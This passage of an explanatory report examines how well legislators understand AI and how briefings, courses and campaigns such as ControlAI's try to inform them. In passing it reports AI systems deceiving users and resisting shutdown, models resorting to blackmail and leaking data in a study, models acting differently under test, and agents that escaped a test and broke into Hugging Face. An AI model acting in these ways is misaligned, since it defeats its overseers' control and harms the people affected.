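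García Martínez, who briefs UK parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, encountered a related misunderstanding. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so. The same confusion between trained models and ordinary software would lead a legislator to look for a faulty line of code. Advocates in two countries describe this confusion, and their accounts are probably accurate, though limited.

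But nobody recorded how many offices already knew. An advocate who explains the same point in 50 meetings is more likely to remember the one Representative who had never heard it than the 30 who already knew it. Mass_Driver was also arguing that AI safety organisations should spend more on advocacy, and García Martínez was making a similar case, so both had reason to choose examples of ignorance. Their accounts show that these gaps exist in some offices that write laws. Estimating how common the gaps are would require asking every office the same question and recording all the answers.

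### Using AI and understanding it

Legislators' use of AI is easier to measure than their understanding of it, because their use shows up in their speeches. In September 2026, The Economist ran parliamentary contributions of more than 100 words through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. The program flagged as much as 20% of what Canadian MPs had said in the House of Commons in late 2025, according to CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026). In a similar study of Britain and Sweden, researchers at Edinburgh Napier University and Chalmers University of Technology found at least one AI-generated paragraph in at least 10% of the Swedish parliamentary texts from 2025–26, according to Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs*.

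Detectors make mistakes, and an aide may have used a chatbot to draft a flagged speech for an MP who has never opened one. Even members who use AI themselves may learn little about it. Scott Reid, a Canadian Conservative, told reporters that he had consulted AI during question period to find out which standing order a heckler was breaking. This is a sensible use, but it shows only that he could ask AI a question. To use the answer safely, he would also have to know that a chatbot can produce a convincing rule that doesn't exist.

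In April 2026, South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy that the cabinet had already approved, after journalists found that at least six of its 67 citations were AI-generated references to articles that didn't exist. Pinto (2026), in *MPs cannot meet overseeing duty if they are unaware of AI infrastructure*, argues that no reviewer thought to check such fluent text. The episode is some of the better evidence of a gap in officials' knowledge because it shows what they did, not just what they said about themselves. It isn't conclusive, since a reviewer who knew that AI can invent citations could still have missed these through haste, and anyone could have caught them by looking up the articles, even without knowing about AI.

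Pinto, who trains South African MPs, opens by asking whether any of them engage with AI. Most say no. She tells them they are wrong, because AI has filtered their spam, ranked their search results and chosen the videos YouTube suggests to them. The MPs had reasonably taken "AI" to mean ChatGPT, as many people now do. But an MP with this narrow idea of AI may never ask whether a government department uses it to decide who receives a welfare payment. Surveys can run into the same problem, because two legislators who use the same tools can answer "do you use AI?" differently, depending on what they count as AI.

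People in government can also use AI often without having settled how to use it safely. Tech Policy Press' *AI reached local governments before policy did* describes a survey of people in US local government, though not a national sample. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least once a month, but most had no policy on it. More than a quarter used free personal accounts for work tasks, and some may not have considered where the text they paste into a chatbot goes.

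Critics quoted by Otterbein and colleagues say that politicians who don't use AI cannot grasp how fast it is changing, and regular use probably does help. A member who has watched a tool fail at a task in January and complete it in June has learned something that is hard to get from a briefing. But the same member could use the tool every day for years without learning that its developer can't recall published weights, or that a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

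### What an objective test would need

Hatz and colleagues suggest that future surveys should find out where policymakers feel least informed and track their competence over time. To measure competence, researchers would have to test what policymakers know instead of asking how informed they feel. Many questionnaires that claim to measure literacy rely on self-ratings. The one in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* calculates "technical literacy" as the average of five answers on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so anyone who strongly agrees with all five statements gets full marks. Center for Data Innovation (2024) also relies on self-assessment for its finding that 31% of UK adults were confident they could explain how modern AI models work.

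For legislators, the questions should resemble the claims they hear in committee. The pass mark should be literacy rather than expertise, in keeping with the view of Combs (2026), in *The most overrated AI question asked of politicians*, that voters shouldn't necessarily expect elected officials to be AI experts. A few invented examples show what such questions could cover:

| A company's claim | What a literate member should notice |
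|---|---|
| "We found the line of code that caused the dangerous advice and deleted it" | A trained model has no such line, so the company must have changed something else |
| "Our model scored 98% on the safety test" | The score depends on the set-up, and the model may have seen the questions in training |
| "If the model we published proves dangerous, we will withdraw it" | People who have downloaded the weights can go on using them |
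| "This model used less training compute than our last one, so it is less capable" | Better training methods can produce a stronger model with less compute |

Multiple-choice questions are the quickest to mark, but guessing inflates the scores. Suppose a test has 20 questions with four options each. A member who knows eight answers and guesses the other 12 will get about three of those right, for a total of 11. A colleague who also knows eight but answers "don't know" to the rest will score eight. Examiners can correct for this by subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer and nothing for "don't know". The guesser then loses three points for nine wrong answers and also scores eight.

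In a test of policymakers' knowledge of AI, specialists who disagree about regulation would have to agree on the answers. Otherwise, the test would reward policymakers for sharing the test writers' politics. This rules out questions such as whether AI threatens humanity's existence. The test writers should also try the questions on AI researchers and on educated people who know little about AI. If trial lawyers with no knowledge of AI did nearly as well as the researchers, the test would be measuring skill at reading questions. Some questions would need replacing every year or so, because answers about what AI systems can do may soon be out of date.

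Getting legislators to take the test may be harder than writing it. An unsupervised online version would be of little use, because a member or an aide could paste the questions into a chatbot. Members also have good reason to refuse, since an opponent could put a leaked score in a campaign advertisement. Anonymity would help, but the members who agreed would probably still be the more confident ones. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing new members during their induction, when most are in the same building, and by reporting how many declined.

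A member's own score would still not measure the knowledge of the people the member relies on. Researchers could test members alone, then give each office a day to answer a second, equally difficult set of questions with help from staff, legislative researchers and anyone else they would normally consult. A member who scored badly alone but well with the office would have good support, at least for questions supplied by someone else. If both scores were low, the legislature would have a stronger case for hiring specialists than for training the member.

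The test should also begin by asking members to rate their own knowledge of AI from 1 to 10. If members with higher self-ratings also scored higher, the older surveys would be more informative than they now seem. If members who gave themselves a 5 did better than those who chose 8 or 9, self-ratings would be a poor way to decide who needs training.

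## What explanations of AI safety are policymakers given?

Policymakers can easily find explanations of AI safety. Campaigners, scientists, universities and parliaments' own staff all produce them, in formats that range from a single page to a three-day course. Some are good, but there is very little evidence of what anyone has learned from them.

### Three documents

The Future of Life Institute's *The Policymaker's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) is a one-page cheat sheet for new members of Congress and their staff. The institute is a non-profit whose co-founder Max Tegmark has long argued for more caution in developing AI. The page defines AI and 11 related terms, lists recent bills and federal policies, and describes seven risks in a sentence or two each. The terms include "fine-tuning" and "red teaming" (testing a model with hostile inputs to find its weaknesses).

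Some of the page's omissions are poor choices, even for such a short page. The glossary has an entry for "compute security" but none for compute, the quantity that decides which developers several AI safety laws cover. The entry on benchmarks omits that a score depends on how the testers ran the model. Under chemical, biological and nuclear risks, the institute describes AI "accidentally" causing the development or release of weapons, which leaves out terrorists who deliberately ask it for help. It adds that researchers used AI to identify 40,000 chemical weapon compounds, without mentioning that identifying a compound on a computer is much easier than making it. The page also went out of date within a week, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which it presents as current policy.

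The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, is at the other extreme in length. According to the House of Lords Library, the 30 countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned the 2025 edition. The Library cites pages 100 to 108 of that edition on loss of control alone. The 2026 edition comes with a summary for policymakers. The full report covers specialists' disagreements as well as their conclusions, but few legislators have time to read a document this long.

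Many policymakers will get the contents of the *International AI Safety Report* second-hand. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK Parliament's upper house, prepared a note on loss of control for a debate on 8 January 2026 that takes about 15 minutes to read. Ten of the note's 44 references are to the 2025 report or an update to it, and its account of how people could lose control of AI follows that report closely. People could lose control passively, by trusting automated decisions too much or by handing over tasks faster than they can supervise them. Or an AI system could actively undermine their control, because somebody designed it to or because its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended.

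More than half of the note is about policy. It covers the UK's existing measures, the government's repeated promises of legislation, and proposals from four outside organisations, including a ban on superintelligent AI and an international "off switch". The library's staff describe these proposals without choosing between them.

The library's note calls superintelligent AI hypothetical and stresses that experts disagree about the danger. Peers did not necessarily adopt this caution. Lord Fairfax, who opened the debate, called the advent of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In a second Lords debate three weeks later, Baroness Foster thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Because campaigners were helping peers at the same time, the speeches can't show what anyone learned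 from the library. No published study seems to have tested whether readers understood any of the three documents.

### One idea explained three ways

The documents are easier to judge by how they explain a single idea, such as why AI systems can behave in ways nobody programmed. That idea surprised the parliamentarians García Martínez briefed.

The Future of Life Institute's guide contains facts that would help explain why an AI system might act against human intentions, but it doesn't connect them. The glossary defines weights as numbers that change during training, so a careful reader could work out that nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. But the entry on loss of control, which describes "a superintelligent AI system acting unpredictably or against human intentions", doesn't mention training or give any reason why a system would act this way. The guide also uses the term "emergent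 capabilities" without defining it. The term usually means abilities that appear in a model although nobody specifically trained it to have them, so a definition would have partly explained why a system might act unpredictably.

Bengio and colleagues give the fullest explanation. They say that models learn from data, and that neither inspecting a model's weights nor testing it reliably shows what it has learned.

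The House of Lords Library's explanation relies on "goal misspecification", in which developers set an objective that leads the system to pursue something they didn't intend. For example, a customer-service model rewarded for every complaint it closes may learn to close complaints without resolving them. Misspecification is a real cause of unwanted behaviour, but a system can also learn the wrong goal when the objective is right. A robot trained to take rubbish to a bin that was always beside a door may go to the door even after someone moves the bin.

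The library's own example is a study in which AI models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information. The example is memorable, and the note makes clear that the company in the study was hypothetical. But it illustrates goal misspecification badly, because the goals were harmless and the note doesn't explain how they led to blackmail. The note also doesn't mention that models learn from data, so a peer could finish it believing that engineers type in a goal and sometimes get the wording wrong.

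| | One-page guide | *International AI Safety Report* | Lords note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the behaviour | None | Models learn patterns from data that nobody wrote down | Developers set an objective with unintended results |
| Most useful inclusion | Weights change during training | The limits of inspecting and testing models | A concrete case, and the disagreement among experts |
| Main omission | Any link between training and behaviour | Advice on what to do, which is deliberate | Learning from data |
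| Overstatement | How advanced a system must be before people can lose control of it | Little on this point | Humanlike intent, in the phrase "decide to lie" |

If a company claimed to have "deleted the line of code" behind some dangerous advice, a reader of the *International AI Safety Report* should see the problem at once. A reader of the one-page guide might see it after some thought about the glossary. The Lords note would not help its readers see it, although it is much longer than the guide and more careful about evidence.

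Events have since made the two shorter documents outdated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* reports that OpenAI said the agents had taken actions that humans did not directly command. These reports don't suggest that the agents were superintelligent, so the guide's definition of loss of control would exclude the incident. The Lords note states that experts agree current systems can't undermine human control. That was a fair summary in December 2025, but it now needs at least a qualification.

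### Courses for staff and officials

A course has more time to explain how AI works, though its organisers may spend that time on other things. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs a three-day Congressional Boot Camp on its campus. Its programme, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists 24 participants for 10 to 12 August. Eleven work for Democrats, ten for Republicans and three for committees. About ten have AI among their responsibilities, while others cover subjects such as health, energy or the budget.

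There are 15 sessions, five each day. All last an hour except the one on national security, which lasts 90 minutes. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the printed descriptions.

| Session | What the description covers | About the technology itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred AI | Who should take part in designing AI | Little |
| Data | Obtaining and cleaning data, bias, privacy | Partly |
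| Compute and chips | How computing power affects what AI can do | Mostly |
| Safe and robust AI | Safety-critical systems such as driverless cars and aircraft | Mostly |
| Governance | Laws, guidelines and government testing institutes | Little |
| Health care | Diagnosis, staff shortages, legal liability | Little |
| Robotics | How machines perceive and act, and the effects on society | Partly |
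| Education | Support for teachers and pupils, children's privacy | Little |
| Public sector | Government uses of AI and the obstacles to them | Little |
| Business | Start-ups, investment and company ethics | Little |
| Scientific discovery | AI in physics, chemistry, biology and cosmology | Little |
| Energy | AI's demand for power and how to meet it | Partly |
| National security | Intelligence, espionage and competition | Little |
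| Law | Applying old laws to a new technology | Little |
| Agents | How agents work, jobs, security, handing over control | Mostly |

Of the 15 and a half hours of sessions, three are mostly about the technology and another three are partly about it, so at least nine and a half go to AI's uses, its effects and the policies that govern it. This balance may be reasonable, since an aide who handles hospital funding may get more from an hour on diagnosis than from one on chips.

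The programme is weaker on AI safety in the sense that recent laws address. The session on safe AI covers machines such as cars and aircraft, and lists the difficulties as biased inputs, changing conditions and decisions that are hard to explain. The session on agents, whose description mentions the "delegation of control", comes closest to covering loss of control. No session description mentions how a language model learns or why its test results can mislead. One participant, who advises Senator Josh Hawley, names AI alignment and control as a special interest, but no session is devoted to either. Speakers may have covered these subjects anyway.

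Participants also hear from people who sell AI or invest in it. The business session has one speaker from Google DeepMind and two from venture capital firms. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, speak at a 90-minute dinner on how the United States can lead in AI. Two other evening events cover jobs and coming advances, and staff also tour a robotics centre and a national laboratory.

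Sources differ on how many staff have attended the boot camp. Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) reports 25 in 2022, and Stanford HAI (2023) reports 28 in 2023. LegiStorm, which uses the lists attached to congressional travel disclosures, counts 24 in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024.

The difference for 2022 is small, and Stanford's later figures support LegiStorm. In 2023, Stanford HAI put the total since its first camp, in 2019, at 76 people. Subtracting 24 for 2019 and 28 for 2023 leaves 24 for 2022, assuming there were no other camps. (LegiStorm dates the first camp to 2022 because it counts only those devoted to AI.) The gap of four in 2023 is harder to explain. The lists may include people who registered and then dropped out, in which case Stanford's lower figure is probably nearer the true attendance. For 2024, LegiStorm's 27 is the only figure. The three camps from 2022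 to 2024 therefore reached between 79 and 84 staff, for a Congress of 535 members.

There is little published evidence on the boot camp's effects. Stanford HAI reports that applications rose 40% in 2023, and it quotes a House committee lawyer who left with "a more nuanced understanding" of AI. It also notes that one early participant had joined President Biden's cabinet, but that person would probably have been appointed without attending the three-day boot camp. None of this measures what participants could explain afterwards, or for how long. Some of what they learn also goes out of date. In August 2022, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson told participants about a study of hundreds of occupations that found none in which machine learning could do every task. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and an aide would be unwise to rely on the finding now.

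Online courses reach many more people. Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, launched its Government AI Campus in July 2023 with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and the Rockefeller Foundation. Two years later it offered four free courses in 11 languages, according to Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus in Action* (2025). The courses cover AI's benefits and risks in government, how AI works, leadership, and health care. About 62,000 people enrolled in a course. Apolitical has also advertised a figure of 100,000 public servants, which includes everyone who used the campus's tools or read its content.

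The United Arab Emirates made the introductory course compulsory for more than 54,000 federal employees, and about half of those enrolled finished it within two months. If the 62,000 includes most of these employees, the total reflects one government's decision more than worldwide demand.

Officials who choose what to learn mostly want help using AI. Apolitical lists about 9,100 registrations for online events on six topics. Nearly four-fifths were for events on using AI tools, working faster with them and writing prompts. An event on regulating AI attracted 845. This preference makes sense for officials who will never draft a rule on AI, but a government could train its whole workforce to use AI and still have nobody who could question a developer's safety tests.

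Apolitical's evidence of success consists of completions, ratings and testimonials. Learners rated their likelihood of recommending the courses at 8.6 out of 10, which suggests they enjoyed them. One story in its report is about Edward Kipkalya, who took a course and then taught young public servants in Kenya. At least half of them changed their perspective according to the headline, but only 40% did according to the text below it. They went from fearing that AI would take their jobs to seeing it as a way to create jobs, a change of attitude that doesn't require understanding AI any better. Apolitical could measure what the courses teach by testing learners before and after and comparing them with officials still waiting for a place.

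### Briefings in person

The most prominent briefing of 2026 was a meeting of about an hour held by Senator Bernie Sanders. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that it would be bipartisan and address the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The planned speakers were Tegmark, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, points out that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks and won a Nobel Prize in 2024, attended the closed meeting on 16 September, according to Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

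When asked how long lawmakers had to put safeguards in place, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". He told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed down, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). A senator would remember this deadline longer than a glossary, but it is a forecast and doesn't explain how people would lose control or which safeguard would prevent it. A technically literate senator might have asked how much of the design work people still do, and what Hinton would expect to see in a year if he were wrong. The Lords note, which emphasizes disagreement among experts, would have prepared a senator well for those questions.

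Cotra's subject was probably easier to learn from because she had studied a real case of agents doing things nobody had told them to do. Senators could therefore ask what the agents did first, who noticed and what might have stopped them.

The public reactions don't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind. According to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, Sanders spoke afterwards of a growing sense of urgency in Congress. But he had organised the meeting because he already thought the danger extraordinary. Representative Ted Lieu compared the Hugging Face attack to science fiction. His reaction is also weak evidence, because he is a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down dangerous systems. A sceptical senator's views before and after the briefing would be more informative.

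Closed sessions probably help members ask basic questions without embarrassment, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the answers. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two academics, Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy, about the nature of AI in a public session that people could watch online. The committee's staff produced a transcript, and members and witnesses had 14 days to send in corrections.

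## Does outreach about AI get lawmakers to engage?

Some lawmakers engage when outsiders contact them about AI, at least by opening a link, accepting a meeting or signing a statement. The best evidence comes from an email experiment in the United States and a campaign of briefings in Britain. The experiment had a control group but measured little more than clicks and attendance at a webinar. The British campaign has got as far as a bill in Parliament, but it has no control group, so nobody can say how much of this would have happened anyway.

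### An experiment with emails

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan in advance so that they couldn't pick the most flattering measure afterwards.

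Each office received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random. Some offices got a narrative, such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others got expert information, in the form of neutral facts and a fact sheet. The control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each group, some emails presented AI as an issue of economic and technological competition and others as an ethical issue. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021.

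To measure engagement, Schiff and Schiff counted clicks on the story or fact sheet, clicks to register for the webinar, and attendance. Engagement was 28% higher with expert information than in the control group, and 34% higher with a narrative. The difference between the two is too small to show that narratives work better than expert information, so they appear to work about equally well. Legislators also engaged as much with emails about ethics as with emails about competition, regardless of party.

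How many extra offices a 28% rise represents depends on how many in the control group engaged. Schiff and Schiff's summaries of their results give the rises but not this base rate, so the examples here use two invented rates and assume that each of the three strategies went to 2,400 offices. If 2% of the control group engaged, that would be 48 offices, compared with 61 for expert information and 64 for narratives. If 10% engaged, the numbers would be 240, 307 and 322. Narratives would have brought in 16 extra offices nationwide in the first case and 82 in the second.

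In each of the 82 extra offices, an aide might have clicked once and closed the page after a few seconds. Some of the rise could also be because the control email linked to a think tank's website, which is less tempting to click on than a story or a fact sheet.

Schiff and Schiff write that stories appear to help legislators "get up to speed quickly", but clicks don't measure what anyone learned. A legislator who read about Williams would know that facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest, but perhaps not how often it makes mistakes or why. A fact sheet might explain both, if the legislator read far enough. Attending the webinar is better evidence of interest because it takes time, but showing that legislators learned from it would require testing them before and after.

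Whether legislators' offices click on a link also depends on details that have little to do with the subject. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials. In the first two, offices opened a fact sheet on substance use more often when the sender included a story of their own.

Engagement was higher in more professional legislatures, which have longer sessions and more staff, and in states that had not yet legislated on AI. These are correlations, since states weren't randomly assigned more staff. But the first suggests that emails may be a poor way to help the legislators who know least. A member in Wyoming or Montana, with about one aide, probably needs the fact sheet more than a member in California does, but seems less likely to open it.

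Anyone who repeated the experiment now would find few states without experience of AI bills. Legislators in 48 states introduced them in the first part of 2026 alone. Chinnu Parinandi, whose study of state AI policy ended in 2022, told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that his team had identified 181 bills and that the study was already dated. Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, collected more than 600 for the years 2017 to 2025, though the two counts use different methods.

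The politics may have changed too. Schiff says early US AI policymaking appeared bipartisan and asks whether it will stay that way. García Martínez reports that, ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, technology companies and investors are raising up to $200 million for two political funds to unseat politicians they consider unsupportive of AI development. An email about ethics that appealed equally to both parties in 2021 may not now. Many legislators have also used a chatbot by now, so a basic introduction to AI probably interests fewer of them, though an email about a particular bill might interest more.

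### ControlAI's briefings

The emails were about competition and ethics. The most detailed record of outreach to lawmakers about loss of control comes from ControlAI. It wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to outcompete humanity and escape anyone's control.

Its staff had no contacts in the UK Parliament when they started, so they wrote to as many parliamentarians as they could to ask for meetings. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. In her sample, 42% were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

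ControlAI asks the parliamentarians it briefs to support a short public statement. Supporters note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. They declare that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they ask the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, although the staff and MPs who first saw the text predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

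García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because they had no colleagues to point to and the risk to their reputations seemed greater. The next 30 or 40 came steadily through one briefing after another. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs through ControlAI's website, and meetings became easier to get.

In meetings, she gives every party the same message. She found that a parliamentarian's background, in computer science for instance, affected the conversation more than party did. She thinks briefers should admit when a question is outside their field. After one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", she began suggesting next steps much earlier. Her advice sounds sensible, but it is based on one campaigner's experience, and she didn't try different approaches on comparable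 groups.

The House of Lords then held two debates in January 2026, one of them on an international moratorium, and peers asked ministers whether they would consider a ban. On 18 March, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to the government's cybersecurity bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, had drafted it with ControlAI's help. The amendment would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

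On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. The bill would ban the development of superintelligence in the UK, with fines or prison for offenders, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It is a private member's bill, meaning an MP outside the government proposed it. Such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support.

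The House of Lords Library recorded that ministers were already promising AI legislation before the January debates, and the campaign is partly an attempt to hold them to that promise. They have not gone as far as its supporters want. In an interview at the end of July for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, still listed formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat among her aims. She welcomed the new prime minister's decision to appoint an AI minister who attends cabinet. The appointment suggests that AI has risen on the government's agenda, but the minister could promote the industry as easily as restrain it.

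### How fast was the campaign?

The fullest assessment of the campaign appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good with limited resources. lgonza, who co-wrote the assessment, belongs to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. The assessment discloses this conflict of interest and that ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft. It is therefore only loosely independent, and most of its data on the campaign come from ControlAI.

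By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 supporters, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About three full-time staff worked on briefing UK parliamentarians, so the campaign gained roughly 31 signatures per full-time staff member per year. lgonza compares the campaign with eight others, two of which collected pledges from voters or local councillors. The monthly averages below are calculated from the totals for ControlAI and four of the others.

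| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 |

lgonza places ControlAI "at or near the top" for speed. This is defensible, but it depends on the counting. lgonza starts the clock in December 2024, although García Martínez dates her first briefings to September. Counting from September gives about 6.3 supporters a month, below the People's Pledge. ControlAI also had only about 46 MPs among its supporters, while the People's Pledge signed up 87 in less time.

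But the other campaigns had advantages. Polls showed 61% of the public in favour of an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began, and the Big Ask asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little. Few parliamentarians had heard of superintelligence in 2024. lgonza also chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns for the comparison, so ControlAI did well to keep up with them.

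The published totals don't show that signatures came faster as the campaign grew, even though García Martínez describes the message as spreading "faster and faster". ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, reported more than 110 UK supporters between December 2024 and January 2026, or about eight a month (Andrea, 2026). The campaign needed at most five a month to reach 125 by 5 May, and at the end of July Ahmed still gave the figure as more than 125. Speeches and questions in Parliament may still have increased, and any campaign will find it harder to win support once the most willing lawmakers have signed.

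ControlAI's conversion rate, the share of parliamentarians who sign after a meeting, is about 48.5%. It reasonably excludes anyone who supported the campaign before the meeting or signed without one. ControlAI has held a little over 160 meetings in the UK. Even if every one had been a first meeting with a parliamentarian who hadn't yet signed, that rate would produce only about 80 supporters. The other 45 or so probably signed by email, or in person before the briefing began. ControlAI credits only five to ten signatures directly to constituents' emails, so many of these supporters may have followed colleagues.

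If so, García Martínez is right that support spreads from one parliamentarian to another. But a supporter who signed before hearing the briefing had not yet learned anything from it.

Backbenchers and peers also have limited power to pass laws, because ministers control most legislation. lgonza counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. These counts show how differently the two sides spend their time, but they don't measure influence, because companies meet ministers for many reasons, including investment.

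### What did the briefings cause?

The conversion rate would be misleading even if every supporter had signed at the end of a briefing, because the parliamentarians who agreed to meet were probably more worried about AI to begin with. Some would have signed without a briefing, after reading a newspaper article. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer found no effects in four randomised experiments with lobbyists in two US state legislatures.

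AI also became more alarming during the campaign. García Martínez mentions two outside causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. The incidents of summer 2026 came too late to explain the first 110 supporters, who had signed by January, but they are a serious alternative explanation for what happened in September. Miotti, ControlAI's leader, also gives outside events much of the credit. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that lawmakers around the world woke up to the threat after Jacob Coxon, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that his colleagues believed superintelligence could kill everyone. Coxon resigned at the end of the summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

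In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September. Sanders's office cited recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to justify it, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. ControlAI had met only 18 members of Congress by May, though it had also briefed people in more than 90 congressional offices and later shared its own draft bill. This other outreach makes the comparison with Britain imperfect, but the bill suggests that politicians can propose a ban after far fewer meetings with ControlAI than it held in Britain.

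ControlAI has a stronger claim to credit for the texts of Sobel's bill, which it drew up, and his amendment, which it helped draft. Parliament might well have debated the dangers of AI in 2026 without the campaign, but it is very unlikely that Sobel would have introduced this particular bill.

ControlAI could get better evidence as it expands into other countries. Its staff can't brief a whole parliament at once, so they could draw lots to decide which members to invite first and compare them with those still waiting. The comparison should include everyone invited, whether or not they accept, because those who accept are likely to be the most interested. Some of those waiting would hear the message from colleagues, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were. Choosing whole regional legislatures by lot would reduce this problem, though a country may have too few of them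 for a precise result.

### Education and advocacy

Education succeeds when lawmakers can judge claims about AI for themselves, including the educator's own, whatever they then decide, while advocacy succeeds when they take the advocate's side. The same meeting can do both. How an organisation would record a parliamentarian who fully understood the briefing but declined to sign can show which matters more to it. An educator would count this as a success, but it counts as a failure in ControlAI's conversion rate.

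ControlAI is open about its aims, and Andrea describes its method as informing people and then asking them to act. García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a parliamentarian understands the issue, but it is mostly evidence of support. Parliamentarians can sign because they trust a colleague or want the government to keep its promises. Berger wants both serious investment in the UK's own AI and recognition of the threat, and another supporter might care about only one of these.

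Speeches are somewhat better evidence of engagement than signatures. Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". His answers to a well-informed sceptic would show whether he can explain why, or learned the claim from ControlAI without the reasons behind it.

Well-informed people also reject the campaign's premise. Some doubt that anyone will build superintelligence soon, or at all. Others think people will be able to control it, or that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Unlike the House of Lords Library, García Martínez treats it as settled that nobody can develop superintelligence safely. A parliamentarian who heard only ControlAI's case might therefore not realise that specialists dispute this.

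President Trump told the United Nations that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Opposing a remedy is different from denying the problem, so someone could agree with him and still think superintelligence is dangerous.

Advocates can teach people things that are true and useful. Parliamentarians who learned from García Martínez that no engineer programs an AI system to resist being shut down can use that fact to argue for a ban or for more research. Educators can't avoid influencing people, because they choose the examples. A legislator who first learned about AI policy through the arrest of Robert Williams would probably start with different priorities from one who first read about competition with China. Companies' experts have a similar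 problem. Nvidia's engineers know a great deal about chips, but Samuel Hammond told Transformer that the company's view of the rules on chip sales is "prejudiced by their revenue strategy".

To find out whether a briefing also educated a parliamentarian, an advocate could end by asking them what the best argument is against what they just heard, and what evidence would change their mind. Good answers would be worth recording even if the parliamentarian didn't sign.

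## Does technical information change how legislators act?

Technical information changes what some officials do, but the effects are mostly small, and the clearest come from subjects on which the parties hardly disagree. This evidence comes from other fields of policy, where researchers have recorded which bills legislators supported after a briefing, how they voted, and in one case which policies mayors adopted. The experiments on AI outreach recorded only clicks and signatures.

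### Fifteen minutes on four bills

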